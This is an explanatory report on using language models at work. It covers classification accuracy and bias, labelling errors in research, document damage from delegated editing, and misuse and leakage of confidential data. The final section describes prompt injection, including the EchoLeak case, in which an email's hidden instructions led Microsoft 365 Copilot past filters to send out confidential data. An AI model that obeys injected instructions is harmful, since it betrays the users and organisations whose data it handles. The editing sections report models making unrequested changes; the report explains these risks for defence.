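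In label scoring, the method used in many of the studies with minimal prompts, software compares the labels' probabilities instead of letting the model write an answer. Suppose the model gives "delivery" a probability of 0.30, "billing" 0.15, "faulty product" 0.03 and the other two labels 0.01 each. These add up to 0.50 because the model might have written something else, such as "This letter". Dividing each by 0.50 gives 60% for delivery, 30% for billing, 6% for faulty product and 2% for each of the others. The answer is always one of the five labels, and the clerk can see that billing came second.

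In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 12,633 social-media posts in five languages, each labelled as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, was equally accurate with both. The researchers couldn't try label scoring on GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model, because its interface gives only the probability of the chosen answer. Typed decision models, a new kind of product, return a probability for every option.

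### Invalid labels and preferred positions

A model that writes its answer can invent a category, such as "refunds", or name two at once. Software that expects one label will fail if it gets two, even though two might be more informative for a letter about both a late delivery and a double charge.

Strong models rarely give invalid answers. GPT-6 Luna failed to name exactly one of the four emotions in only 9 of 50,532 answers. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small open model, gave non-existent labels to 8% of news articles, while four other models did so less than 1% of the time. Small changes to the set-up can also matter. Qwen3.5-2B gave 6 invalid answers with Italian instructions and 178 with English ones. These errors are mostly a nuisance because a program can check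 each answer against the list and ask again, though this check can't catch a wrong label that is on the list.

A model may also favour an option because of its place in the list or the letter beside it. *GYROval* (2026) cites tests of older models on 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C. The letters influenced the models' choices more than the positions did.

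Among newer models, the order of the options mostly affects small ones. Piccolo and colleagues varied the order so that each emotion appeared once in each of the four positions. A model unaffected by order would choose each position 25% of the time. GPT-6 Luna stayed within 0.7 percentage points of that, but Qwen3.5-2B chose the first option about 36% of the time. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the options changed 0% to 2.4% of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model's answers, although the three test sets had only 58 to 106 items each.

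Categories with a natural order, such as low, medium and high urgency, may be harder to protect from position bias, in which the order of the listed categories affects the model's choice. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) found that no correction it tested eliminated this bias, and that settings which worked well in one case did not always work in another. A clerk who uses a model to sort letters can check for the bias by having it sort the same letters again with the list of categories reversed.

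A model can also make mistakes when a label covers more than its name suggests. In GoEmotions, one of Piccolo and colleagues' ten datasets, "joy" includes many milder positive emotions. GPT-6 Luna and the two best decision models did noticeably worse on this label than classifiers trained on the dataset. The researchers suspect that the prompted systems relied on the everyday meaning of "joy", but they couldn't prove it. A complaints office could have the same trouble if its "staff conduct" category includes long phone waits.

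### Prompted models against fine-tuned encoders

Most comparisons use the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy for each label. For "privacy", precision is the share of letters filed under privacy that belong there, and recall is the share of real privacy complaints that the system files there. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

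Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The best macro-F1 scores of each kind were:

| Dataset | Labels | Training examples | Best encoder | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (short opinions) | 2 | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
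| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia (types of thing) | 14 | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

Classifying a million texts cost an estimated $5 to $33 with an encoder and $192 to $2,702 with a prompted model. The encoders were also usually faster, although GPT-4o was faster than two of the three on the long film reviews.

Valdes Gonzalez concludes that encoders are the better choice for routine classification at scale. That seems right for a company with millions of texts and a large labelled collection. But the encoders had at least 25,000 labelled examples, and the estimates leave out the cost of labelling and training. At the rate for GPT-4o on film reviews, sorting 10,000 letters would cost about $8, much less than paying staff to label thousands of them. Prices have also fallen, with Piccolo and colleagues putting GPT-6 Luna at roughly $20 per million short posts.

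Even on a harder task, a smaller set of examples can be enough for a fine-tuned model to match a general-purpose one. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short passages that each contained a contradiction, such as training that is mandatory in one sentence and voluntary in another. The models had to identify which of 11 kinds of contradiction each passage contained. An encoder with 300 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4,158 passages, got 61.9% right. GPT-5.4, given definitions and one example per label, got 61.3%. The 0.6-point gap is about 11 of the 1,782 test passages, so this is a tie. Fine-tuning took about four minutes on one graphics processor.

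Both scores are low, perhaps because some of the categories overlap. Language models wrote all the passages and labels, and no human checked them. One of those models was a smaller relative of GPT-5.4, which could have given GPT-5.4 an advantage.

Prompted models did better in Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues' study, which used 14 test sets in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. Of the ten systems ranked on each set, GPT-5 had the best average rank (2.29), followed by GPT-4o (2.36) and the fine-tuned encoders (3.21). Most prompted models matched or beat the encoder at judging the sentiment of parliamentary speeches. The encoders beat most of them at identifying topics and genres, where the right answer depends more on the dataset's own definitions. The encoders were also faster. On parliamentary topics, the encoder took 0.02 seconds per text and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds.

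The most recent comparison, by Piccolo and colleagues, shows that an average score is a poor guide to how well a model will classify an office's own letters. Across the ten datasets, GPT-6 Luna had a mean macro-F1 of 0.706, against 0.717 for an encoder fine-tuned on each dataset. GPT-6 Luna led by 14 points on a set of German Reddit posts with 1,388 training examples, but trailed by 22 on GoEmotions, which had 24,802. The researchers estimate that on a new dataset it could score anywhere from 24 points below the encoder to 21 points above it. The amount of training data probably explains part of this variation, but two other datasets with few examples showed no clear winner.

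When Piccolo and colleagues tested the same type of encoder on datasets other than the one it was trained on, its average score fell to 0.553, about 15 points below GPT-6 Luna. An office that borrows another company's complaint classifier, or whose own complaints change a lot, might therefore do better by prompting a large model. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues describe a way to combine the two methods, in which a large model labels the examples used to train an encoder, saving most of the manual labelling.

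### Two prompts that are each 90% accurate

Suppose the office also marks 10,000 letters as urgent or not urgent. Two clerks write different prompts, each with 90% accuracy, so each prompt gets 1,000 letters wrong. If the prompts have no errors in common, they disagree on 2,000 letters. If their errors are independent, they both get about 100 letters wrong and disagree on about 1,800. The prompts agree on every letter only if they make exactly the same mistakes.

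The number of letters reported as urgent is the true number, minus the urgent letters missed, plus the false alarms:

| Prompt | Urgent letters missed | False alarms | Reported as urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 1,800 (18%) |
| B | 300 | 700 | 2,400 (24%) |

If the office switches from prompt A to prompt B between two quarters, the number of urgent complaints appears to rise by a third, although nothing in the letters has changed. In the most extreme case, one prompt's only errors are misses, and 10% of letters are labelled urgent, while the other's only errors are false alarms, and 30% are. Accuracy alone can't show this difference because it counts misses and false alarms equally.

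The wording of a prompt can change how a model classifies real data. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings of the same request, while replacing words with synonyms moved them by only about 3 points. Changing the model can have a similar effect, since *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that even leading models often disagree with one another and may make different kinds of error.

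Some labels change when the same prompt is run again. When Piccolo and colleagues ran the same prompts through GPT-6 Luna a second time, 95.4% of the answers stayed the same, and its overall score barely changed. At that rate, about 460 of the 10,000 letters would get a different label on a second run. Many of these are probably borderline cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, across 64 versions of a prompt, labels generally varied more on texts that human annotators also disagreed about.

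### LLM hacking

People often use labels to draw a further conclusion, such as whether privacy complaints have become more common since the company launched a new website. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions in social science. The paper uses "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

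One study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including judging the political leaning of party manifestos and detecting misinformation. All the texts already had reference labels, mostly from people. Eighteen models, ranging from 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, labelled the texts at temperature zero. Each task had five to seven reasonable prompts, 199 in total, and the models produced 13 million labels.

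The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the reference labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A difference counted as significant if one at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the groups were really the same. Compared with the reference result, a model's labels could lead to four kinds of error:

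- A Type I error is a false positive, where the model's labels show a significant difference and the reference labels don't. The office would conclude that privacy complaints had changed when there was no good evidence of it.
- A Type II error is a false negative, where the model's labels miss a significant difference. The office would overlook a real rise.
- A Type S error has the wrong sign, so a rise looks like a fall.
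- A Type M error has the right sign but the wrong magnitude.

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2.

For GPT-4o, the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, so an ordinary choice of prompt led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. For the smallest models the figure was about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference, its estimated size was within 10% of the reference only 2.7% of the time.

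Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt to suit. In 94.4% of cases where the reference labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, that fell to 69.7%. A suitable choice could also hide a real difference in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%. Readers would have trouble spotting this, because each combination looks reasonable by itself.

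The 94.4% figure is partly due to the number of attempts, since each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations. The 26.3% figure is more worrying for an honest researcher because it is GPT-4o's average false positive rate without any searching, and it would be zero with perfect labels.

High accuracy lowered the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't remove it. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when a model makes more errors on one of the groups being compared than on the other. Suppose privacy problems are equally common among people who complain by email and by post. If the model misses 20% of the privacy complaints sent by email and none of those sent by post, the problems will look more common among people who write by post.

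The exact risk is uncertain. Researchers treated the reference labels as correct and dropped texts on which annotators disagreed. They also counted a conclusion as wrong whenever it crossed the 5% threshold, and a few changed labels can push a borderline result across. False positives reached nearly 70% among such borderline cases, but errors remained common well away from the threshold. The models tested are now old. The best current ones would probably do better, but GPT-6 Luna's scores on emotions suggest that they still make many labelling errors.

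Older classifiers can distort conclusions in the same way, but Baumann and colleagues point out that rewording a prompt takes far less work than training a new classifier. Many researchers seem unprepared for this risk. Of the 85 papers in Baumann and colleagues' literature review that recommended language models for labelling, 48 disregarded validation.

### Remedies

The researchers tested 21 ways of using a small set of human labels to reduce these errors. The simplest was to ignore the model and analyse only the human labels. With 100 randomly chosen texts, this cut false positives to about 10%, compared with 30–38% for approaches that used uncorrected model labels. Such a small sample misses many real differences, but with 1,000 human labels the overall risk fell to about 20%, the best average result of any method.

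Statistical corrections use the human labels to estimate the model's errors. Suppose the model, using prompt A, marks 18% of all 10,000 letters as urgent. Staff label a random 500 of them and find 20% urgent, while the model marked 18% of the same 500. The model's figure is 2 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the letters is 20%. If the model and the staff disagree on 10% of letters, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 500 human labels alone, so the model's labels make this estimate only modestly more precise.

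The corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested are more elaborate versions of this idea. One brought false positives down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed differences, by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. The best method therefore depends on which error is worse. An office looking for early signs of a safety problem may prefer some false alarms to missing a real one, while a researcher announcing a discovery should be stricter about false positives.

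Better models and prompts helped less. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled sample lowered the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Detailed instructions and worked examples can improve accuracy, but they made little difference to the risk once the researchers accounted for accuracy.

To prevent deliberate hacking, Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models, prompts and settings in advance and report every combination they try. A complaints office can similarly keep the same prompt and model for as long as it compares figures over time. If it has to change either, it can also run the new version on last quarter's letters, so that both quarters' figures come from the same classifier.

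## What goes wrong in editing?

A clerk who asks a system to correct the spelling in a reply also wants it to leave everything else alone, but rarely says so. An edit can therefore go wrong by changing too little or too much. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a request to correct California's January electricity total in a workbook from 20,705,477 megawatt-hours to 20,075,477, and to update the slides for a meeting. The system must update the workbook, the chart on the slide and the conclusions that depend on the figure, while leaving the source records and the figures for other states and months unchanged.

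Users are more likely to notice a missing change than an extra one, since they naturally look first at the passage they asked about.

### Local changes and full rewrites

A traditional spell-checker compares each word with a dictionary, marks the ones it can't find and suggests replacements. It may miss a real word in the wrong place, such as "form" for "from". If a clerk accepts "received" for "recieved", the program changes that word and leaves the rest of the letter as it was.

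When a language model corrects a letter, it often writes the whole letter out again, one token at a time. It has to copy even the sentences that need no correction, and it can make an error at any token. Suppose a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.9999, independently of the others. It would copy a 600-token letter without error 94% of the time, but a 5,000-token report only 61% of the time.

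Developers can reduce this risk by having the model return only a list of replacements, each with the old passage and the new one. Ordinary software then applies them, so text that isn't on the list can't change. This works well for small corrections, but reorganising a report affects nearly every paragraph, so the list would have to replace most of the text.

### Measuring damage by undoing the edit

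Damage from editing is hard to measure because there is usually no correct edited version for comparison. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoid this problem by asking a model to make an edit and then reverse it in a fresh session. If the model made both edits perfectly, the result would match the original document.

One of their documents is a non-profit's accounting ledger. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in date order. If an expense has disappeared or an amount has changed, the model has made a mistake.

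The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, subtitles, music notation and Python code. Each environment contains a real document, usually of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and five to ten pairs of edits. It also includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the model doesn't need, as a real office folder might. The researchers ran 19 models through ten round trips (20 interactions) per environment, starting each round trip from the result of the last. They repeated some edits when an environment had fewer than ten pairs.

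A program scores the final document from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the original. Each domain has its own scoring rules, so that harmless differences don't count. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

A model could score well on this test by returning the document unchanged both times. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 examine about 12,400 individual edits. It judged that the models had attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. The attempt was only partial in about one case in six, which probably made those edits easier to reverse and the scores slightly too high.

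### Results after 20 interactions

Every model damaged the documents, and the three best lost about 25% of the content on average. The last column of this table shows what the score would have been if each round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
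| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | below 1 |

For Gemini, a constant rate would give 0.968^10 = 0.72, or 72%. The researchers observed 80.9%, so the damage builds up more slowly over time.

One reason is that the damage is very uneven. Suppose three quarters of the documents survived every round trip intact, while the other quarter lost 12.8% of their remaining content each time. The average score would be 96.8% after one round trip (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.872) and about 81% after ten (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.872^10), which is very close to Gemini's actual results.

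The individual runs show something like this pattern. Models often reproduce a document almost perfectly for several rounds and then ruin a large part of it in one. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. Only 38% of Gemini's runs had one by the end, but these failures accounted for 86% of all the content it lost. The calculation that assumes independent copying errors therefore describes the losses poorly.

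Documents also degrade more slowly when the same edit is repeated. In a separate test with one document per domain, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after making and reversing the same edit ten times, but 66.9 when the edits varied. Many of the later round trips in the main experiment repeated earlier edits, so a real workflow with a new request each time could damage documents more than the main results suggest.

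A short trial is a poor predictor of how a model will do over a longer period. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions and 16 points apart after 20. The damage continues after 20 interactions. GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 when the researchers extended the test to 100.

Scores were lower on longer documents. In a test on five domains without any irrelevant material, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 interactions on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant material from the main experiment raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8. A clerk can benefit from both effects by giving the model only the part of the file that needs editing.

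### From missing content to wrong content

Laban and colleagues also separated missing content from content that was present but wrong. If a recipe starts with 20 ingredients and comes back with 18, its coverage is 0.90. If its overall score is 0.75, then 0.10 of the 0.25 loss counts as deletion (1 − 0.90) and 0.15 as corruption (0.90 − 0.75).

Deletion caused 70–73% of the damage by the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures can misclassify deletions, because the count stays the same when a model drops one ingredient and invents another. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, the models differed less, and deletion made up 28–43% of the failures.

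Stronger models do less damage when they edit documents, but a larger share of the damage is hard to see. For example, a clerk may notice that a ten-page file has lost two pages, but is less likely to notice that three dates have changed.

### Python and basic tools

Python code was the main exception. The researchers consider a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain where most models reached this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached it in 11 of the 52 domains.

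Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. Developers can also check code automatically during training by running it, which may help explain the result for Python. A company whose programmers are happy with a model's edits can't assume it will edit its complaints files equally well.

When the researchers gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, all four did worse, even though a model with these tools doesn't have to write out the whole document. Their scores fell by about 6 points on average. GPT-5.4, the best of the four, fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

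The models often used the tools to write out whole files anyway. GPT-4.1 edited by running code only 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 45% of the time. A short program also couldn't complete the tasks alone, and the tools gave the models more text to read. The experiment shows that access to tools isn't enough, but it is a weak test of local replacement because many of the edits required reorganising the whole document.

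### Limits of the benchmark

The risk of a simple correction is probably lower than these results suggest. Splitting a ledger into files and merging it again is much harder than changing a date, and nobody checked the document between steps. The method also can't show whether a mistake happened during the edit or its reversal. A good score shows only that the content survived, since a poor edit can be easy to undo.

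The paper attracted enough attention that its authors published a reply. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of task success or of what users get from AI. It adds that the basic tools don't represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised software. This is plausible, but the reply contains no measurements of how much such products help.

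Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in the study, and nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 results for them. They would probably score higher, since the score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the versions tested came out only 16 months apart.

### Unrequested changes in office files

Newer products still make unrequested changes. Wu and Wu gave three products 170 editing tasks on spreadsheets, presentations and documents. One of the products, OpenAI's Codex, ran at least partly on GPT-6 Sol. On the 50 easiest tasks, Codex made every requested change but also altered something else in eight files, all of them spreadsheets in which a hidden worksheet became visible. This is harmless if the worksheet holds the options for a drop-down menu, but serious if it holds customers' bank details and the file is about to be sent outside the company.

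Other errors came from changing too little or losing something attached to the old text. WorkBuddy, another of the products, changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the invoice had to comply with the rules. In another file, it reportedly replaced a formula for an average with the current result, which was correct at the time but wouldn't update when the data changed.

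On the 50 hardest tasks, which each involved three linked files, no product met every requirement. However, the automatic checks were strict and could reject acceptable alternative wording, so people might have found some of these files usable.

*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on correcting the formatting of a single object, such as a heading or a table, in real Word documents. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document, it changed something other than that object in 10.4% of runs. Common failures across the study included altering text and spreading formatting to unrelated objects.

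People also found these tasks hard. Nine annotators working in Word got every required detail right in 34.0% of them, compared with 40.7% for Claude. The changes the annotators made were usually correct, but they forgot some. This comparison covers only the requested changes, so it doesn't show whether people were better than Claude at leaving the rest of the document unchanged.

### Asking for fewer changes

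Extra changes are easiest to measure in code, where researchers can insert a small bug and know what the smallest repair would be. Zhu, Lim and Kan did this with 400 short Python functions in *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026). In one case, changing a single line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks and data conversions that nobody had requested. Its version passed all five tests, so a team that looked only at test results would have missed the extra changes.

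The researchers measured how much of each function a model changed beyond the smallest repair needed to fix the bug, on a scale where 0 means nothing extra. The average across 50 combinations of model and settings was 0.195. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request lowered it by about a third, to 0.131. The share of successful repairs also rose by 2.3 percentage points.

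The instruction helped most with the models that made the most unnecessary changes. GPT-5.5's score for excess editing, at a high reasoning setting, fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 made few unnecessary changes to begin with and barely improved. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce unnecessary changes. Some of the larger repairs were legitimate alternatives, but people who examined 100 of them judged that 82% of those they could classify contained unnecessary edits.

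### Changed meaning in lightly edited prose

A similar instruction seems to offer less protection for prose. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Each student had written a draft and revised it after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, and asked for changes ranging from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

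One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new wording reverses the comparison and no longer supports the conclusion that America isn't ready. The edit also removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The result is grammatical, so a quick check for errors would probably miss these changes.

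The models also changed the writers' voice. Even when asked for minimal edits, they used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions usually changed the use of any type of word by less than 5%. In a complaints office, "I was sorry to read that you waited eleven days" might become "Sincere apologies for the significant delay", which is less personal and leaves out how long the customer waited.

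To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used a model that turns each essay into a list of numbers, so that similar texts end up close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the language models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The shift was largest when the models were asked to complete or expand the essays, but it was still substantial with minimal edits. This measure also responds to vocabulary and style, so it can't show how often an argument changed. The self-driving example shows that a request for grammar corrections can lead to a changed argument, but not that this is common.

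The experts' comments also complicate the comparison. They covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model asked to correct only the grammar also received reasons to change the argument. But the comments can't explain all the changes, because the shifts in emotional language were even larger without them. All three models were also small or inexpensive, and the best current models may follow such requests more closely.

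A clerk who wants only spelling and grammar corrected can avoid much of this by asking the model for a list of errors and proposed corrections instead of a rewritten letter. If the model has already rewritten the letter, a program that compares the two versions can mark every difference, including any in sentences the clerk had no reason to reread.

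## What misuse does an open-ended prompt make likely at work?

An error happens when a system fails at something the user legitimately wanted, as when a summary leaves out a deadline. Misuse is a use that the system's owner hasn't approved or that wrongs somebody, and it can happen even if every output is accurate. A manager could ask the complaints office's drafting tool to rank the clerks by how sympathetic their letters sound. The ranking might be accurate, but the office bought the tool to draft letters, and the clerks don't know the manager is using it to grade them.

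Some misuse is deliberate, as when a researcher chooses the labelling prompt that gives the desired finding. Offices can also drift into misuse. For example, a clerk asks for summaries of complaints, later asks which complaints look weak, and eventually rejects those without reading them. The system's answers then determine which complaints are rejected, though the clerk never decided to use it that way.

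In *Governing General Purpose AI*, Maham and Küspert (2023) separate the risks of unreliable models from the risks of misuse, meaning harm by malicious actors. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), which advises Australian organisations, also counts inadvertent misuse. The broader meaning suits offices better, because a customer whose complaint nobody read is just as badly off when the clerk meant no harm.

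### Use beyond the approved purpose

The five-label letter sorter can't rank job applicants. Building a system to do that would be a separate project, so several people would hear about it and some might object. With a general-purpose system, a manager only has to write a new prompt. The supplier, login and screen stay the same, so the people who approved the tool for drafting may never find out.

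Approval for one use doesn't carry over well to another. Wang and colleagues point out that the same model can help with hiring, lending, children's stories and legal documents, uses that raise different concerns and fall under different rules. An office that has checked whether a tool writes polite letters has learned almost nothing about whether it treats older applicants fairly.

A recent American court case shows how quickly a chatbot can end up making decisions. In April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and culture. According to SDNY Blog, which covers the court, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, controlled which grants were selected and did not follow the agency's established review process.

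The ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies that sued over the cuts, says the officials gave ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one was "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It says they entered the chatbot's yes-or-no answers and reasons in a spreadsheet, and used the resulting list instead of one that NEH staff had prepared. Kornfield reports in *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* that the officials hadn't told the chatbot how to define DEI. One of the projects labelled as DEI was an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

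On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in a 143-page opinion (Bloomberg Law, *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million*, 2026) that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to direct them. The officials had violated the right to free speech by targeting grants for the viewpoints they expressed (First Amendment Encyclopedia). The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any such classification, but McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" (PBS).

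The officials who wanted these cuts got more than a thousand verdicts from ChatGPT without settling what the question meant. They could have made the cuts without a chatbot by searching the descriptions for certain words, but they would have had to write the list of words. To train a classifier, they would have needed a definition and labelled examples. Other people could then have examined the list, or the definition and examples, before the letters went out. The case didn't depend on a rule that limited ChatGPT to other work, so it isn't a simple example of staff exceeding an approved purpose.

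Task-specific systems don't prevent this kind of misuse entirely. They produce a narrower range of outputs, but people can still misuse those outputs, as when judges read too much into COMPAS scores.

The usual defence is a purpose rule, which lists what staff may use a tool for. To keep use from drifting beyond that list, the rule has to cover decisions as well as prompts. "Clerks may use the tool to summarise complaints" still allows a clerk to reject a complaint based on the summary, so the office would need to add that a person must read the original complaint before rejecting it. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, counts as the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's obligations. Neither the rule nor the law physically prevents misuse, because staff can still type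 a forbidden request into the prompt box.

### Confidential material in prompts

To get a summary of a letter, the clerk has to give the system the letter, including the customer's name, address and perhaps details of an illness. If the clerk uses a personal account on a public website, the text goes to a company that has no contract with the office. The company may store the text and, depending on the account's settings, train future models on it.

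In March 2025, a former contractor of the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT without authorisation to use the tool. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows of information about people in a housing programme for flood-prone areas, including names, contact details and some health information. The state government disclosed the breach that October and estimated that it affected up to 3,000 people, though it had found no evidence that anyone had made the data public.

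Harmonic Security, which sells software for monitoring employees' use of AI, examined 1 million prompts and 20,000 files that employees sent to AI tools between April and June 2025. It found sensitive information in 4.37% of the prompts and 22% of the files. In a smaller sample from late 2024, it found sensitive information in 8.5% of prompts. The two samples covered different sets of tools, so the lower rate in 2025 doesn't show that people became more careful.

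Surveys give much higher figures because they count people instead of prompts. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, including by uploading sensitive company information to public tools. The two kinds of figure are compatible. If 4.37% of prompts contain something sensitive and prompts are independent, the probability that an employee includes something sensitive at least once in 20 prompts is

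1 − (1 − 0.0437)^20 = 0.59, or 59%.

In practice, sensitive prompts probably cluster among people who handle personnel files, contracts or customer records, so the share of employees would be lower.

Harmonic has a commercial interest in finding leaks, and companies that install its software may not be typical. Putting sensitive data in a prompt also isn't necessarily a breach. If the office has a contract that forbids the provider from keeping its letters or training on them, pasting in a customer's address may be no worse than storing it with any other supplier.

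A task-specific system can have the same problem. In 2017, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that search engines had indexed texts that employees of the oil company Statoil had pasted into Translate.com, a free translation site. The texts were exposed because employees had sent them to an outside site, not because of how many tasks the software could do. Conversely, an office can run an open general-purpose model on its own computers and keep everything inside the building. General-purpose systems mainly increase the variety of material at risk. People give a translation site only text they want translated, but they have a reason to give a chatbot payroll spreadsheets, draft contracts and notes from disciplinary meetings.

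Software can block some confidential information before it leaves the company. Card numbers and tax numbers follow fixed patterns, so a program can find them easily. It will have more trouble recognising that an ordinary paragraph describes an unannounced redundancy plan. Providing an approved tool with suitable contract terms probably does more good than a ban alone, since a clerk with 60 letters to summarise and no approved tool could still use an unapproved one on their phone.

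### Prompt injection

Outsiders can also misuse an office's system without logging in to it. Suppose a customer's letter about a claim includes a sentence asking any AI that reads it to describe the claim as already approved. If a clerk asks the system to summarize the letter and the system follows that sentence, the customer has carried out a prompt injection.

This is possible because, as in translation, the request and the letter reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and ends, and they train models to treat the letter as material to work on instead of instructions to follow. But this, like the model's other behaviour, is only a learned tendency, and unusual text can overcome it. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in database programs by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name couldn't run as a command. That fix isn't available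 for an ordinary language model, because it has no separate input for the letter.

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, explains that an outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee a single email. When Copilot later read the email during ordinary work, instructions in it could make Copilot send out confidential data, even if the employee hadn't clicked on anything. The attack got past a filter for injected instructions and a feature that removed suspicious links, and it sent the data out through a Microsoft site that the software trusted.

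Aim Security, which found the flaw, reported it in January 2025 (Willison, 2025), and Microsoft fixed it before the details became public in June. Aim Labs (2025), the company's research group, knew of no affected customers. It also believed that no administrator setting or change in users' behaviour could have prevented an attack, so training employees to spot suspicious emails wouldn't have helped.

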